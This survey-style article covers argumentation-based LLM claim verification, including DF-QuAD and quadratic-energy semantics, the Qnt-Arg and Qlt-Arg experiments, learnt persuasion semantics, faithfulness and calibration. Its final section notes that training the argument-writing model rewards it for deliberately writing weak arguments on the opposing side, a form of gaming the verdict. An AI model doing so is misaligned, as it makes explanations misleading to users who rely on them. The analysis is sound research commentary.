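One of Freedman and colleagues' examples is the claim that drinking milk is a good idea when you have a cough. Milk's use as a traditional remedy supports the claim, and the lack of scientific studies confirming that it works attacks it. Suppose there is a second supporter, that warm drinks soothe the throat. The claim and both supporters have a base score of 0.5, and the attacker has 0.9.

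A user might object that a lack of studies is weak evidence against a remedy, and lower the attacker's score to 0.5:

| Attacker's base score | Combined support | DF-QuAD aggregate | Claim under DF-QuAD | Claim under quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.15 | 0.43 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Under DF-QuAD, the edit changes the verdict from false to true, as would any score below 0.75. Under quadratic energy, the claim scored just above 0.5 before the edit, so switching formulas would also have changed the verdict, even without the user's objection. *ArgLLM-App* (2026), an interactive version of the system, displays the graph with its base scores and lets users choose a semantics other than DF-QuAD.

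Freedman and colleagues prove that, under DF-QuAD, adding an argument on the claim's side, or raising the base score of one already there, never lowers the claim's strength. The same edits on the opposing side never raise it. The result relies on each argument having only one path to the claim, so that no argument can help both sides. An edit may still have no effect, as in the earlier example of a claim with two full-strength attackers. Quadratic energy satisfies a strict version of the guarantee.

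The guarantee also holds for mistaken edits, because the formula does not account for whether an objection is good. Each edit changes only one graph, and the language model may make the same mistake on the next claim.

### How much the arguments add

Freedman and colleagues tested seven language models on three sets of 500 claims, about common misconceptions, questions that need several steps of reasoning, and medical problems. Averaging their results over all 21 combinations gives:

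| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ask the model whether the claim is true | 66% |
| Ask the model for its confidence | 66% |
| Let the model reason in writing first (chain of thought) | 68% |
| Graph, claim starts at 0.5, depth 1 or 2 | 60% or 62% |
| Graph, claim starts at the model's confidence, depth 1 or 2 | 66% or 65% |

The graph is therefore as accurate as direct questioning only when it starts from the model's own confidence. If the verdict depends on the arguments alone, accuracy falls by four to six points.

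In the Kepler example, most of the claim's final strength comes from its starting strength. The supporter has strength 0.85 and the attacker 0.70, which together would raise a neutral claim from 0.5 to 0.575. The published strength is 0.75, so the claim must have started at about 0.71. The two arguments add only about 0.04, and the graph contains no argument for the starting value.

### Graphs built around speakers

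In November 2026, Han and colleagues tested whether graphs designed for a particular task do better. Their first task, predicting the outcomes of debates, used 2,186 yes-or-no questions from six data sets, such as whether a reply changed a forum user's mind, which side won a debate, and whether the petitioner won a US Supreme Court case.

Qnt-Arg has the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash write one argument from each speaker's perspective and state whether it supports or attacks the claim about the outcome. At depth 2, the model writes one supporting and one attacking argument per speaker, each aimed at an argument from the first layer. The model then scores the validity of each argument, which becomes its base score, and of each link, which becomes its edge weight. The claim's base score comes from Perplexity Decider, a "decision model" that returns scores for given answers instead of writing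 text. Qnt-Arg computes the verdict using DF-QuAD with edge weights.

| Method | Accuracy on all debates (%) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek, asked directly | 74.38 |
| DeepSeek with chain of thought | 75.62 |
| Majority of five DeepSeek answers | 76.44 |
| Decision model, asked directly | 76.99 |
| Original argumentative method, depth 1 or 2 | 65.69 or 64.64 |
| Qnt-Arg, depth 1 or 2 | 78.32 or 78.41 |

Qnt-Arg at depth 2 answers 31 more questions correctly than the decision model alone. Of these, 22 come from the Supreme Court cases, where Qnt-Arg's accuracy is 81.0% and the majority vote's is 83.6%. On the other five data sets, the graph raises or lowers accuracy by less than 1.5 points.

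Much of Qnt-Arg's accuracy also comes from the decision model. If the claim starts at 0.5, accuracy drops to 74.75%, about the same as asking DeepSeek directly. If it starts at DeepSeek's confidence, accuracy is 75.30%, which is below the majority vote. The graph beats the simpler methods only when it combines two different models.

Other comparisons also support the design. Replacing the separate edge weights with a single score per argument lowers the accuracy to 76.72%. Removing both the edge weights and the decision model's score lowers it to 72.37%, still almost eight points above the original method without the same two features. Arguments tied to real speakers therefore seem to help a lot. The formula also helps, since DeepSeek was right in only 75.07% of cases when the researchers gave it the same graph, with all its scores, and asked it for the verdict.

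One example is a public debate on allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport. The claim was that the side in favour would gain more support, and the decision model gave it a score of 0.385. The graph raised this to 0.526, and that side did win. Two rebuttals brought the score above 0.5 by weakening arguments against the claim. With their edge weights set to 0, the score is 0.492.

### The cost in model calls

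Han and colleagues do not report how many model calls their method needs, but we can estimate the number from its design. With N speakers, the model makes N calls to write a graph of depth 1 and 3N calls for depth 2. If it scores each argument and link in a separate call, the total is 3N + 1 at depth 1 and 9N + 1 at depth 2, including one call for the claim. For eight speakers, this makes 25 and 73 calls, compared with one for a direct answer and five for the majority vote. With the second layer of arguments, the method answers only two more of the 2,186 questions correctly.

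A system could save computation by building a graph only when the decision model's confidence is low. When confidence was at least 0.8 (about 1,270 questions, inferred from the reported figures), the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. On the remaining questions, it added a net 39 correct answers, raising accuracy by about four percentage points.

### Graphs built from retrieved evidence

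The second task was to check claims against passages retrieved from the web. The table shows the accuracy with ten passages per claim on three data sets:

| Method | CONFACT (%) | AVeriTeC (%) | DeepFact-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek with the passages | 78.23 | 78.00 | 83.00 |
| Decision model with the passages | 76.27 | 80.00 | 86.00 |
| ArgRAG | 68.69 | 62.31 | 79.50 |
| Qnt-Arg | 69.51 | 76.38 | 84.00 |
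| Qlt-Arg on every claim | 80.33 | 77.89 | 82.00 |
| Qlt-Arg with filter | 78.40 | 80.50 | 84.00 |

ArgRAG (2025) and Qnt-Arg treat passages as arguments and compute the verdict with quadratic energy. Both are less accurate than the decision model that takes the passages directly as input, on all three data sets and also with five passages instead of ten.

In Qlt-Arg, the second method that Han and colleagues propose, if two passages contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the other. Dung's cautious rules then determine which passages to accept, without using gradual strengths. DeepSeek gives the answer based on all the passages, their credibility scores and their acceptance labels. Because the graph informs this answer but does not determine it, the graph is not a complete explanation.

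In 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the data set, the graph accepted every passage and so could not distinguish between them. The researchers therefore added a filter that uses Qlt-Arg only when the graph rejects at least one passage. With the filter, Qlt-Arg is 0.17 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate than DeepSeek given only the passages on all three data sets. But they designed the filter after analysing results on the same data, so the gains may be smaller on new claims. On CONFACT, acceptance labels helped only when combined with credibility scores, and without the scores they lowered accuracy from 78.23% to 76.72%.

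### A strength formula learnt from debates

All these systems fix the semantics in advance. In *Learnable Multi-Attribute Gradual Semantics for Predicting Persuasion in Argumentative Debates*, a paper from the 2026 KR conference on knowledge representation, Pireaud, David and colleagues instead learn it from data. They aim to predict how a debate changes a participant's opinion, not whether a claim is true.

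Their data are 600 debates in which each participant was either a person or the language model GPT-4. Participants rated their agreement with the topic from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. Language models split each debate into statements, 27 on average, and identified the attacks and supports between them. They also rated every statement on ten attributes, such as clarity and emotional appeal, and every edge on seven. The topic is an argument whose base score is the participant's opinion before the debate and whose computed strength is the predicted opinion afterwards.

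Training adjusts the numbers inside the formula. These include the weight of each attribute, separate weights for attacks and supports, and an exponent w in the influence function. For a positive aggregate z, one version of this function moves the base score towards 1 by the fraction z^w / (1 + z^w), which is quadratic energy when w is 2. Pireaud and colleagues trained 324 combinations of such functions by gradient descent and tested them on 90 debates:

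| Prediction | Most common answer (%) | Best graph neural network (%) | Best learnt formula (%) | Average over ten random starts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the participant changes position | 61.1 | 66.7 | 72.2 | 65.0 |
| Direction of the change | 46.7 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 40.0 to 43.2 |
| Size of the change | 46.7 | 47.8 | 48.9 | 39.3 |

The results in the fourth column are the best test scores among hundreds of formulas, so they are probably too high. When the researchers retrained the best formulas from random starting weights, average accuracy on two of the three tasks fell below that of always giving the most common answer, although one random start reached 54.4% on direction. Even the 72.2% is not significantly better than always giving the most common answer (p = 0.064, before correcting for the choice of the best formula). A fixed formula that used one attribute per statement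 and one per edge reached 71.1%, which is one fewer correct answer across the 90 debates.

Pireaud and colleagues leave the theoretical properties of the learnt formulas to future work, but some of these follow from the definitions. The best formula for changes of position counts only the strongest attacker and the strongest supporter, which limits how far a strength can move, as with the strongest-only semantics described earlier. The fraction above is at most 1/2 for this formula, so a participant who fully agrees at the start cannot fall below neutral. The formula therefore violates open-mindedness. It also violates strict monotony, because weaker arguments have no effect.

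The best formula for the size of a change adds up strengths, with separate weights for attacks and supports. This formula violates duality and the Franklin principle unless training makes these weights equal. All the learnable weights are non-negative, so adding a supporter still never lowers the strength of the argument it supports.

Such violations may be acceptable in a model of persuasion. People may well react more strongly to an attack than to an equally good support, and a formula that describes their reactions should then give attacks more weight. Using such a formula to judge whether a claim is true needs a different justification.

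### The dispute over faithfulness

The main argument for these systems is that the verdict follows from the graph. When a language model writes out its reasoning and then answers, the answer may not depend on that reasoning. With DF-QuAD, anybody can recompute the verdict from the base scores and edges. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, call the verdict faithful "by construction" to the arguments and scores that determine it. In the test where DeepSeek judged a finished graph, its verdicts differed from the formula's often enough to lower accuracy by three points, which supports this distinction.

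Critics can still object that the explanation doesn't justify the base scores. In the milk example, the formula shows why an attacker at 0.9 defeats the claim, but not why the attacker should have that score. The language model assigns the score through a process that stays hidden. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* describes a system in which the agent that writes an argument also assigns its base score, so nothing else checks the score before the formula uses it.

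The model's hidden judgements can also affect which arguments appear. The original prompt instructs the model to write an argument only if it finds a convincing one. Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, noticed that the prompt's wording made attacks conditional on the claim possibly being true. A model that classed a claim as certainly false could therefore produce no attack on it. They corrected the prompt, but the model can still leave either side without an argument.

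### Calibration of the scores

A model's confidence is well calibrated if it matches the model's accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) measured calibration on texts from the US central bank. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 17 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 22 for GPT-5-mini and 25 for GPT-5-nano. Corrections fitted to labelled examples reduced these gaps to between 3 and 8 points. Such corrections are harder to apply to base scores, because there is no correct label for how compelling an argument is.

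Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by judging the scores by the accuracy of the verdicts they produced. They compared simple prompting with three more complex methods, which generate ten answers and measure how much the answers agree. Prompting gave the best accuracy in 25 of 36 settings and was never significantly worse than the best method. They took this to support the view that prompted confidence can be well calibrated.

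Their Brier scores are more mixed. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a claim's strength and its true label, 0 or 1, so a system that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25. Prompting scored worse than 0.25 in 11 of the 36 settings, all with the two smaller models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. GPT-4o mini always scored better, from 0.135 to 0.225. More capable models may therefore give more useful scores.

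Prompted scores also tend to bunch together. In *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) found an average score of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.11 over ten debates. They adjust each score according to how predictable the model finds the argument's wording, which raises the standard deviation to 0.25. However, their method rescales predictability to run from 0 to 1 within each debate, which largely guarantees a wider spread. Predictable wording also doesn't necessarily indicate a good argument.

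### Variation between runs and wordings

The models generate arguments partly at random, so a second run can produce a different graph for the same claim. The overall accuracy seems fairly stable. Zhou and colleagues repeated the original experiments with Gemma 2 and GPT-4o mini, using the same claims and the corrected prompt, and every accuracy was within three points of the earlier figure. But two runs with the same accuracy can still give different verdicts on many claims, and users want an explanation of the verdict on a particular claim.

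The wording of an argument also affects the score a model gives it. When Freedman and colleagues had a model score paraphrases of the same argument, the scores had a variance of 0.013, or a standard deviation of about 0.11. In the milk example, lowering the attacker's score by a little more than 0.15 changes the verdict, so rephrasing that argument could sometimes be enough.

Graphs extracted from existing debates have another source of error, because somebody has to decide which statements attack or support which others. For *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, experts in EU politics labelled 481 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 76.6% of them. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the final labels for 74%. Some of these errors may come from ambiguity in the debates, but the formula doesn't account for doubt about an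 edge unless that doubt is included in the edge's weight.

### Training the scores

Freedman and colleagues (2026) try to improve the base scores by training the model that assigns them. Their method classifies claims as true, false or uncertain, where uncertain means a strength between 1/3 and 2/3. Because DF-QuAD is differentiable almost everywhere, backpropagation can pass the error in the verdict back to the model.

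On 750 claims, this raised accuracy from 58.5% with prompted scores to 67.7%, slightly above the 65.9% of the best model that predicts the label directly. On AVeriTeC, balanced accuracy rose from 40.6% to 46.0%, compared with 48.5% for the best direct model and 33.3% for guessing. Training the model that writes the arguments helped much less. It also rewards that model for writing weak arguments on the wrong side. If it learns to do so, the arguments may determine the verdict before they are scored.

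On the 750 claims, the trained scores that gave the most accurate verdicts were worse guides to the quality of the arguments, which is what readers would naturally take the scores to measure. The researchers checked how closely the scores matched the intended ranking of arguments by quality, where 1 means perfect agreement. Prompted scores reached 0.88, but the trained scores that gave 67.7% accuracy reached only 0.71. Additional training on ranking and paraphrases raised agreement to 0.92 but lowered accuracy on the 750 claims to 58.4%. It did not lower accuracy on AVeriTeC.
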